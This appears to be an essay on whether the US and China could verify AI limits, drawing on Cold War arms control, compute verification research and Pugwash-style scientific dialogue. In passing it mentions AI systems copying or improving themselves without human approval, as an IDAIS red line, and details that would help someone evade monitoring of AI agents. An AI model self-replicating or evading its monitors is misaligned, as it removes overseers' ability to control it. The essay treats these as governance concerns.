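American leaders talk mostly about winning. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Trump's argument against slowing down is also about staying ahead. Bessent, however, counts uncontrolled AI agents among the common threats.

Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities as well as risks China had not faced before. Chinese officials have called for brakes on AI but objected when American companies proposed slowing down.

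None of these statements includes a probability, and leaders have reasons to exaggerate the danger if they are behind and want a rival to slow down, or to play it down if they are ahead. Some company executives are more specific about what the winner might get. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A government that believes him will accept more risk to win.

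Leaders' beliefs are hard to infer from what their countries do. In the game, states race if they put the risk at 5 per cent, but may also race at 20 per cent if they distrust each other. If both governments privately fear a catastrophe, reliable evidence of the other's restraint could be enough to stop them racing. If either thinks the risk is small, it will keep racing unless someone can impose a penalty, and it will probably resist any agreement that creates one.

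Leaders can change their minds about a technology within a few years. In June 1967 Kosygin resisted McNamara's case for limiting missile defences. By the spring of 1970 his government was ready to accept a single site around Moscow. It probably changed its position because it had learned how easily an attack could overwhelm the system, and perhaps also because Soviet scientists had discussed the problem with American ones.

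## Verification and the problem of revealing secrets

Two governments that both fear an AI race may keep racing if neither can tell whether the other has stopped. Either could show that it had stopped by letting the other's inspectors look anywhere, but the inspectors would also see things that could help their own country win a war or the race. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in almost every Cold War arms negotiation. They mostly signed agreements that satellites could check until 1987, when they found a way to admit inspectors while limiting what they could see.

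### Enough access, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that distrust, the usual explanation for arms races, does not fully explain them. A state may refuse to disarm because its rival might cheat, but the rival can prove that it is not arming by opening its territory to inspectors, who cost far less than weapons. States often refuse such inspections, and their refusal still needs to be explained.

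Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring an arms deal involves a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two states continue arming, even though a deal would leave both better off.

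Some deals, which Coe and Vaynman call closed, need no access because each state relies on spies and on its national technical means, such as satellites and seismometers. The trade-off arises only in open deals, where a state also helps its rival check on it, for example by admitting inspectors or handing over data.

The severity of the problem of revealing secrets depends on what the states want to limit. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear bomb, requires inspectors at a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning that material into bombs could require inspectors at many military bases, because a small team can do the work quickly and pass it off as a test of ordinary explosives. Secretive governments also have more to lose from any visit because their rivals know less about them. In that respect, the Soviet political system made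 arms control harder because of its secrecy rather than its doctrine.

### The model in symbols

Coe and Vaynman derive these claims from a game between state A, which monitors, and state B, which might arm in secret. In each round B can spend k on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. Let S be the value that the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and let G be what B gains if it arms successfully, compared with what it would get as punishment for cheating. A number δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. A deal can deter B from cheating if

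δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is B's expected gain from one attempt, minus its cost. The left side is the most A can offer B for keeping the deal, multiplied by the chance that the attempt makes B lose that reward. B loses it if the attempt succeeds, because A then learns of the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

Suppose S is 20, λ is 0.1, k is 1, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If arming would gain B 50, the right side is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 and the left side is 2 + 18τ, so A must detect at least 11 per cent of failed attempts. If arming would gain B 100, the right side rises to 9, and A must detect at least 39 per cent.

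In an open deal, B can raise τ by granting more access, but that access also improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race. The deal fails once the value of those prospects to A, plus what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, exceeds the total the two sides are dividing. For the deal to hold, τ must be at least τ_min, or B would cheat, and no more than τ_max, or A would exploit what it had learned. An open deal is therefore possible only if τ_min ≤ τ_max. If τ_max in the example were 25 per cent, the two states could make a deal if B would gain 50 by arming, but not if it would gain 100.

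If inspections revealed nothing of military use, there would be no maximum, and the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The model's result depends on the generous assumptions that monitoring costs nothing and that each side knows exactly what the other has at stake.

Iraq in the 1990s shows what can happen when a government misjudges what its rival stands to lose from inspections. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing United Nations inspectors seeking access to his palaces and the offices of his security service. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. An international inspectorate can avoid the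 trade-off between verification and secrecy only if the inspected state believes the inspectors will keep its secrets from the other side.

### Slow and fast violations

The chance of catching a violation also depends on how long the violation takes. Suppose each month's monitoring has a 20 per cent chance of catching a secret project. A project that takes 12 months goes undetected with probability 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent, and one that takes two months with probability 0.8², or 64 per cent. To catch the short project as reliably as the long one, the monitors would need a 74 per cent chance of catching it each month.

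These figures are based on treating each month's chance of detection as independent. But if a satellite misses a hidden site in January, it will probably miss it in February too, so lengthy projects may go undetected more often than calculated.

Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could do without inspectors. AI developers can build faster. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. With the same monitoring, a secret project of that length would escape detection 41 per cent of the time.

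### Satellites and the failed freeze of 1964

Both superpowers understood the trade-off early. The CIA warned in 1951 that more thorough inspections would make it harder for Moscow to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan would have let each country fly aircraft over the other, but the Soviet Union rejected it in 1955 as a cover for spying. American analysts concluded in 1963 that Moscow objected to inspectors mainly because it feared they might find targets for an attack. The same fear had helped defeat a complete ban on nuclear tests.

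In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Soviet Union accepted inspections on a continent where they could expose few military secrets. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that ideology was not the reason it refused inspections at home.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' numbers of long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. It asked for extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. American officials did not really want them either, because they worried that Soviet inspectors would learn about American re-entry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry its warheads back through the atmosphere. But they thought they could not verify a freeze without such inspections, so the proposal failed.

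Eight years later, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the Interim Agreement, which limited launchers without using inspectors. The negotiators chose launchers because American reconnaissance satellites could by then reliably count silos and submarines, but not missiles. Satellite images also could not show how many warheads a missile carried. This may be another reason, besides the politics Cameron describes, why the 1972 agreements did not limit multiple warheads.

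Better satellites were probably only one cause. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind in numbers, so it had good reason to refuse one with or without inspectors. Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe added in 2023 that the missiles had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from large, well-known launch centres.

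Even a closed deal needed some cooperation. In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide anything from them. The Interim Agreement on offensive weapons contained the same promises. These promises were easy to make because the satellites were already overhead and neither side had to change its existing construction practices. But blinding a satellite, or covering a silo to hide the inside from satellites, now broke the treaty even if the silo contained nothing illegal. The United States and China could make a similar promise not to disguise the cooling equipment and power lines of their data centres.

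### A sensor at the factory gate

Satellites could not verify limits on intermediate-range missiles, which were smaller and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed to abolish these missiles and verify the ban with "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any site that might be involved, but Moscow refused.

American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might see under the same rules, including stealth technology and advanced radar. Some nicknamed the plan "Fruit Loops", because it would have let Soviet inspectors into Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up inspections altogether. In the final weeks of the negotiations, American officials were still trying to exclude some of their own sites.

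One factory was especially difficult to verify because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the Soviet Union could keep. The two looked alike from outside and had the same first stage. Inspectors could have told them apart by opening every canister, but they would also have learned how the SS-25 worked.

The American solution was a kind of X-ray scanner at the factory gate. It measured the second stage through the closed canister, which was enough to identify an SS-20, and revealed little else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another instrument, which distinguished the missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Soviet officials stayed wary and later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

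The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 combined continuous monitoring at the gate of one factory in each country with short-notice visits to other listed sites. Both sides knew some violations might go undetected, but they preferred that risk to giving each other unlimited access.

The treaty depended on a political decision as well as engineering. In August 1986 the head of the Soviet General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, told the Politburo that Western inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised the divisions were. The political leaders outvoted him because they had concluded that secrecy mostly spared the generals embarrassment and did little for the country's security. A Soviet leader who still believed the generals would probably have rejected the scanner too.

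The scanner was available partly because American officials had asked Sandia National Laboratories in late 1983, after the first round of talks broke down, for ways to monitor factory gates. Like the spare draft of the Test Ban Treaty, it came from work that began before the politics were favourable.

### Vaynman and Volpe's two tests

For any technology that states might want to limit, Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use, and how widely the armed forces and the economy rely on it. Monitors need more access if the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used.

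| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: fewest obstacles to a deal | Warships: states rely on their own intelligence or tightly limited inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

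Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". The Biological Weapons Convention, the main agreement in that zone, has no international verification system.

A technology can also move into the dead zone as it develops. In the 1960s the superpowers could agree not to put nuclear weapons in orbit because they could recognise each other's few satellites. By 1978, when they discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, many spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair or wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington regarded as civilian, and the talks failed.

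Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Military AI may differ from civilian AI only in its code, and both may soon be in use almost everywhere. Daley thinks the computing clusters used to train frontier AI are less hopeless, because they are large industrial installations that need thousands of chips and a lot of power.

The two views are compatible because they concern different limits. Inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban on military AI, but under a cap on all large training runs they would not have to work out what each run was for. Such a cap would also restrict civilian companies. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar option between the world wars, when governments could have made mechanised armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles. The cost to the civilian economy could have ruled that out. A general cap on training also would not help with the second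 test, since inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its other work.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Nuclear inspectors check the sites that a country declares and search for secret ones, partly with tips from national intelligence agencies, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains. Inspectors under an AI agreement would have to do both, and searching for secret sites would be harder.

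Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think an inspectorate could track new chips reliably. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They would also have to enter Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement.

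The chips already in use are more of a problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that further work could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above that size but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

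Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide. A government that disguised a site might conceal 10,000 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out as many as 100,000. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, are more optimistic and think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 chips. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement, because it depends partly on capabilities those services keep secret.

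The amount of computing the agreement allows also matters. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach three of these limits if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed.

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ calculations | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁷ calculations |
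|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

If satellites can reliably find sites with more than 10,000 chips, they can do much to enforce the loosest limit. They are nearly useless for enforcing the strictest one, because a smaller site could break it before the next monthly check. A strict limit therefore needs inspectors, chip registers and informers, which bring back the trade-off between verification and secrecy that the superpowers avoided by using satellites.

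### Work that leaves little to count

Computing power is only a rough guide to what an AI system can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations. If they halved the requirement every year, after three years 1,250 chips could do what had once taken 10,000, and satellites would probably miss them. The parties could lower the limit to keep up, but would then have to monitor many more sites.

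Research into better AI methods is hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs with much of a physical footprint, and that AI research needs relatively few chips. Inspectors could read published papers, as the IAEA does with nuclear science, but this would catch only people who were not hiding their work. To find secret research, they would depend largely on whistleblowers and spies.

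A cheater could also divide a large training run among many small sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect a ban on large runs to encourage this. After training, inspectors could not be sure of finding every copy of the weights. Daley points out that a finished model can gain new abilities without further training if its owner gives it more computing power to work through each problem.

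### Checking a computation without seeing it

Inspectors can count the chips at a known data centre, but they cannot tell by looking what the chips are calculating. The company could show them its code, data and weights, but these are what a rival would most like to steal. The inspectors need a tool, similar to the 1987 scanner, that would confirm that a training run was legal and reveal nothing else.

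*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to check how a company uses its AI chips without revealing its secrets. In a simplified version, the company keeps a sealed record of everything its chips have done. Power meters, or devices that intercept the data passing between chips, separately measure how much computing took place. A small cluster of computers that both governments have examined then repeats randomly chosen parts of the work and compares the results with the record. The inspectors learn only whether the record is accurate and whether it accounts for all the computing.

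Random checks need only a small sample. If one in twenty entries in the record were false, repeating 60 entries chosen at random would expose at least one false entry about 95 per cent of the time. Measuring the total amount of computation is harder. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days. If the meters were accurate only to within 5 per cent, the company could hide about 1.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is more than the strictest proposed limit.

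Baker and colleagues identify six potential layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices on the connections between them, and sensors such as power meters. The three human layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The human layers could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The technical layers would probably be easy to evade until engineers solved a long list of problems.

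Trust in the hardware is one of those problems. In its *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements, MIRI warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. The Chinese and American governments also have little reason to trust monitoring features inside chips from the other country. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. The method supplies raw evidence of what the chips did, but someone would still have to work out whether the parties had kept the agreement.

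Physical inspection is more developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it ready for use, but cites an earlier judgement that the most demanding type of audit is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Such an audit would combine surprise visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

### Could better technology ease the trade-off?

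Optimists believe that research can solve most of these problems. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that serious effort could make rules for AI in data centres verifiable within a few years. Their scheme would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified. Even they expect severe difficulties with AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, though engineers have yet to build or test many of the devices. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers published in November 2026, argues that verification could allow the United States and China to cooperate more on risks that cross borders.

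Daley is more doubtful, because better tools for detecting violations are also better tools for spying. Even a series of reports stating only that a laboratory had kept the rules might reveal how often it ran experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite pictures and job advertisements, or store them until it had better AI to analyse them. The laboratory's government would respond by sharing less information, which would leave more doubt about compliance, and politicians in the other country would then demand more access.

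He suggests designing monitoring systems that keep evidence of compliance separate from all other information and let the inspected state check what has left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information on six small tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

The events of 1987 count against the most pessimistic version of this argument. A better instrument gave the Americans the evidence they wanted and exposed less than a human inspector would have. But the scanner only had to measure a solid object, and Soviet engineers could work out what it could detect. A monitoring device in a data centre would handle far more information, and an expert might fail to find a flaw hidden in its chips or software.

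Private companies own many American and Chinese data centres, which may make them easier to open to inspectors than Soviet missile factories were. Coe and Vaynman expect civilian sites to hold fewer military secrets. But frontier laboratories own some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world, and the same data centres may also serve intelligence agencies and armed forces.

### What governments could check now

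With existing tools, Washington and Beijing could agree to give notice of very large new data centres. Each could check the other's announcements by satellite, much as the superpowers counted silos. This closed deal would pose little risk to secrets, but on its own it would only provide warning.

They could also declare how many AI chips they have at their main sites and let inspectors count them. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. The inspectors would need to enter the buildings but would not need to see any code. Their count would still reveal how much computing power a country could mobilise, which its armed forces might want to keep secret.

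A complete shutdown of a known data centre would be easy to verify, because inspectors could check that the power was off without learning what the centre had been used for. But if every known site were idle, a hidden one would be much more valuable. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring has to be better when a country has more to gain from cheating. For the same reason, they think a ban on all nuclear weapons would need closer checks than a limit of a hundred.

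Governments cannot yet reliably verify a cap on training in working data centres without revealing more to each other than they would probably accept. A ban on certain kinds of research would be even harder to check. A rule that models must pass safety tests before release would also be hard to enforce because, as MIRI notes, AI abilities are advancing faster than evaluators can test them.

How much uncertainty to accept is a political decision, as it was when the superpowers argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven. Joint tests could at least settle some technical facts beforehand. Daley's example is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban. AI is changing too fast for that schedule, so he proposes short rounds of tests, which unofficial experts or separate national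 teams could start before their governments reached any agreement.

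## Pugwash and the sharing of safety knowledge

Scientists from the two blocs discussed nuclear weapons unofficially at the Pugwash conferences years before their governments signed the Test Ban Treaty. Admirers of the conferences credit them with an idea for policing a test ban and with helping to persuade Soviet leaders to oppose missile defence. If such contacts did change policy, AI researchers could start similar work before the US and China agree on anything.

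### From a manifesto to Nova Scotia

Pugwash grew out of a manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell published in London in July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death, and nine other scientists also signed. It warned that the hydrogen bomb had put the future of the human race in doubt, and it urged scientists to meet to discuss the danger. According to Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld was the only signatory from behind the Iron Curtain. Russell had also written to the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who replied cautiously but positively, with the approval of the Communist Party leadership. Skobel'tsyn wanted a meeting to edit the text first, however, and no Soviet scientist signed.

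In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, hosted and paid for the meeting. The scientists talked in private but published a statement of their findings. Later conferences did the same as they grew. The two 1962 conferences were both in England. *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) describes the one in Cambridge as small and informal. The one in London a month later had 175 participants.

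Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had signed the manifesto, ran Pugwash until 1973. Rotblat (2001) recalled that contact with Soviet scientists was impossible under Stalin, and that preparations for a conference began soon after Stalin died in 1953. The organisers had to wait for a change in Soviet politics that they did not cause.

### Access without independence

The American physicist Victor Weisskopf wrote in his memoirs that Soviet participants always defended their government's position, while Western scientists could say what they thought. He still found the contact useful, because the Soviet scientists were so close to power that an idea could quickly reach senior politicians in Moscow, sometimes even Khrushchev. In *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), the historian Fabian Lüscher thinks Weisskopf underestimated his Soviet colleagues, who were loyal both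 to the party and to other scientists. In their reports to Moscow, they stressed the points on which Pugwash agreed with Soviet policy. This helped to keep the meetings going, but it makes the reports a poor guide to what the scientists believed.

The party also used Pugwash for propaganda. Soviet newspapers presented it as a worldwide association of scientists whose views matched the party's, and Eaton received the International Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. By then the organisers had cut their ties with him because his anti-war work looked pro-Soviet to many Americans. The US Senate's internal security subcommittee still portrayed Pugwash as a dangerous communist front in 1961.

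American participants had their own constraints. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who worked in the Soviet archives, notes in his introduction to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade advisers to the government's arms control agency to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. But dissenters faced far harsher consequences in the Soviet Union. The physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote two letters to Pugwash, in 1975 and 1982, criticising Soviet science diplomacy and the limits of the East–West dialogue. He wrote the second in internal exile, and it never reached the anniversary meeting it was meant for, according to the conference paper *Two Letters to the Pugwash*.

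### Sealed seismic stations

At the London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly suggested a way round the dispute over test ban inspections. Governments would place unmanned seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", in earthquake-prone regions. A newsletter from FAS, the American scientists' federation, explained in early 1963 that the recording equipment would be sealed, and that an international body or the other side would have some control over the equipment and its data. A nearby station can pick up weaker tremors than a distant one. The seals would show if the host country had tampered with the record, and there would be no crew who could spy on missile bases.

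Khrushchev took up the idea within three months. His December letter offering Kennedy two or three inspections a year also offered three of these stations. The Americans were interested but saw the stations as a supplement to inspections rather than a replacement. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that the proposal had helped make a settlement seem possible before the talks stalled again over numbers.

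The stations would have needed to be very good to settle that argument. About 100 tremors a year went unexplained. For seven random inspections to work as well as the 20 Washington first wanted, the stations would have had to explain 65 of those tremors without mistaking a secret test for an earthquake.

The idea of using black boxes reached the top of the Soviet government but did not affect the Test Ban Treaty, which did not need them because it left out underground tests. The idea was more useful in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

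Official talks between experts had gone less well. In 1959, American and Soviet specialists discussing how to detect underground tests disagreed about data, theories and instruments, and interpreted the evidence along national lines, according to Physics Today. Scientists negotiating for a government have to defend its position, but at a private meeting they can suggest ideas the government is free to disown. That probably helped in 1962, although the Soviet participants are unlikely to have backed the boxes if they had expected Moscow to object.

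### Persuading Soviet scientists about missile defence

American scientists argued against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in January 1964, more than three years before McNamara made the case to Kosygin. Their argument came from a wider body of American thought on arms control, which the political scientist Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), traces to a group of strategists and scientists in the late 1950s. The group first persuaded the US government, and the idea of arms control then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings like Pugwash.

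Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, the fullest study of this influence, argues that foreign scientists and activists sometimes played a crucial part in Soviet policy because they supplied a closed society with information and ideas. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* tests each step of Evangelista's account of missile defence. For that account to be right, the Americans must have convinced Soviet scientists, the scientists must have told their leaders, and the leaders must have changed policy because of what they heard.

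The evidence for the first step is good. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who knew him before and after thought the meetings had changed his mind. He had some reason to be sceptical at first. Soviet military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so they were unlikely to worry that missile defences would encourage first strikes.

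Soviet scientists could have read the argument for limits in American journals, but those journals discussed missile defence in terms of American interests. In person, an American they had come to trust could explain why limits would benefit the Soviet Union and answer objections over several meetings. Soviet and American scientists had almost nowhere else to have that conversation when Pugwash began.

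It is much harder to show that the scientists convinced their leaders. Those who attended Pugwash had links to Brezhnev, Kosygin and the Soviet commission on arms control, but there is very little record of what they told them. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them. Political leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet–American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. Evangelista also suggests that a KGB agent in the Soviet delegation may have reported directly to the leadership, in which case the party's surveillance of its scientists would have helped to spread an American idea.

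Rani thinks two explanations of the Soviet decision are about equally likely. Soviet leaders may have still hoped that missile defence could work, in which case the scientists' warnings were probably crucial. Or their technical advisers may all have decided that it could not, so the leaders gave up little by accepting a limit and gained a diplomatic success. The CIA's 1970 report on the cuts to Moscow's defences supports the second explanation, as does the Glassboro summit, where the scientists' argument had evidently not yet persuaded Kosygin.

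In a discussion of her study, Rani said she did not think Pugwash was necessary for the ABM Treaty, since Moscow might have accepted an American proposal anyway. She also doubted that it had much effect on the limits on offensive weapons. A historian of arms control objected that Pugwash is a famous success and therefore a poor guide to what unofficial talks usually achieve. Rani replied that she wanted to know how much such talks could achieve at their best. That is a fair reason to study Pugwash, but it does not show that a new dialogue would achieve as much.

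Historians may never settle how much Pugwash influenced policy. Kraft and colleagues note that many of the relevant records remain classified and that informal talks are hard to assess. Some of the surviving records come from people who had reason to exaggerate Pugwash's influence. The Pugwash Newsletter (1964) reported "little doubt" that discussions at its conferences had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations, but its main evidence was that the ideas were similar. Millionshchikov wrote his report on the first 15 years of Pugwash, which Evangelista found in the Moscow archives, to persuade the Soviet government to keep supporting Pugwash.

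### Locks for a rival's weapons

Scientists can also help a rival handle its own weapons more safely. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia.

His best-known example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right numbers. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. A thief or rebellious officer who got hold of a locked bomb could not easily set it off. Washington wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech.

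A description of the early locks was useful because they were fairly simple. Soviet engineers who knew the principle could design their own version without seeing an American weapon. American engineers later built the locks deep into the warhead, so that anyone who tried to bypass them would disable the weapon. They could not teach another country to build such locks without discussing how a warhead works.

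Ding finds that sharing complex safety methods of this kind requires passing on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experts gain by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Specialists from both countries have to work together for a long time to pass it on, and each government has to trust them not to give away too much. Complex methods therefore usually require a much better relationship than simple ideas, which can reach an enemy even when relations are terrible.

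The later cases broadly fit this pattern. American and Russian weapons laboratories worked closely on nuclear security in the 1990s, when the Cold War was over and Russia badly needed the help. American and Chinese laboratories also began to cooperate then, but the United States did not share its locks, and the exchanges ended amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training but again withheld the locks. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

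Complexity may be only part of the explanation. China had far fewer warheads than the Soviet Union and was thought to store most of them apart from its missiles, so an unauthorised Chinese launch was a smaller danger to Americans. Washington therefore had less to gain from helping China, regardless of what sharing the locks would have revealed. With only four cases, it is hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

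The United States and China cooperated on protecting nuclear material and opened a joint training centre outside Beijing in 2016. Their official cooperation on nuclear security has since stopped. In July 2026, experts from both countries met at the centre for a Track II (unofficial) dialogue, according to NTI (2026), which co-hosted it. They could still compare ideas about risks, but occasional meetings are a poor way to pass on skills that take years of shared work to learn.

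### What rivals in AI could share

AI safety knowledge also ranges from simple rules to skills that are hard to write down. Two laboratories could easily agree that nobody should be able to copy a model's weights without a second person's approval. Training a frontier model to follow instructions reliably is much harder to teach, and it also makes the model more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to improve safety. Companies later used it to turn language models into popular chatbots.

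*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, examines whether joint research would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for joint research. The same tests could also be used to sort other kinds of safety work roughly by how suitable they are for cooperation.

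| Subject | Fairly safe to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | What the AI system did and how people stopped it | How the developer trained it |
| Dangerous abilities | Which abilities to test for, and how to run a fair test | Questions and answers that would help someone make a weapon |
| Theft of weights | General rules for access, staff and equipment | The defences of a particular laboratory |
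| Monitoring of AI agents | The general method, and how often it fails | Details that would help someone evade it |
| Verification | Designs for seals and meters that both sides can examine | The code, data and weights of the models being checked |

Even safe sharing could backfire if it made a government more willing to take risks. In the racing game with invented payoffs, suppose that shared research cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 5 per cent. If two states were going to race anyway, the average result for each would rise from −18 to −4.5. But if both had been holding back out of fear, each would now do better by racing, and once both raced, the average result for each would fall from 0 to −4.5. Since American and Chinese companies are already racing, help with safety looks more likely to do good than harm.

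### AI scientists in the same room

The closest thing to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. Its founders included the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Most participants are senior academics, and some are policy specialists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

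The group met in Shanghai in July 2025, this time with Geoffrey Hinton. In a statement, it asked governments to require developers to provide evidence of safety before deploying powerful models, and called for red lines that countries could verify. A broader meeting in Singapore that April had produced a list of research priorities, the *Singapore Consensus*, with contributions from American and Chinese institutions and several leading companies. The *Singapore Consensus* compared AI developers to rival aircraft makers, which share safety information because a crash is bad for all of them.

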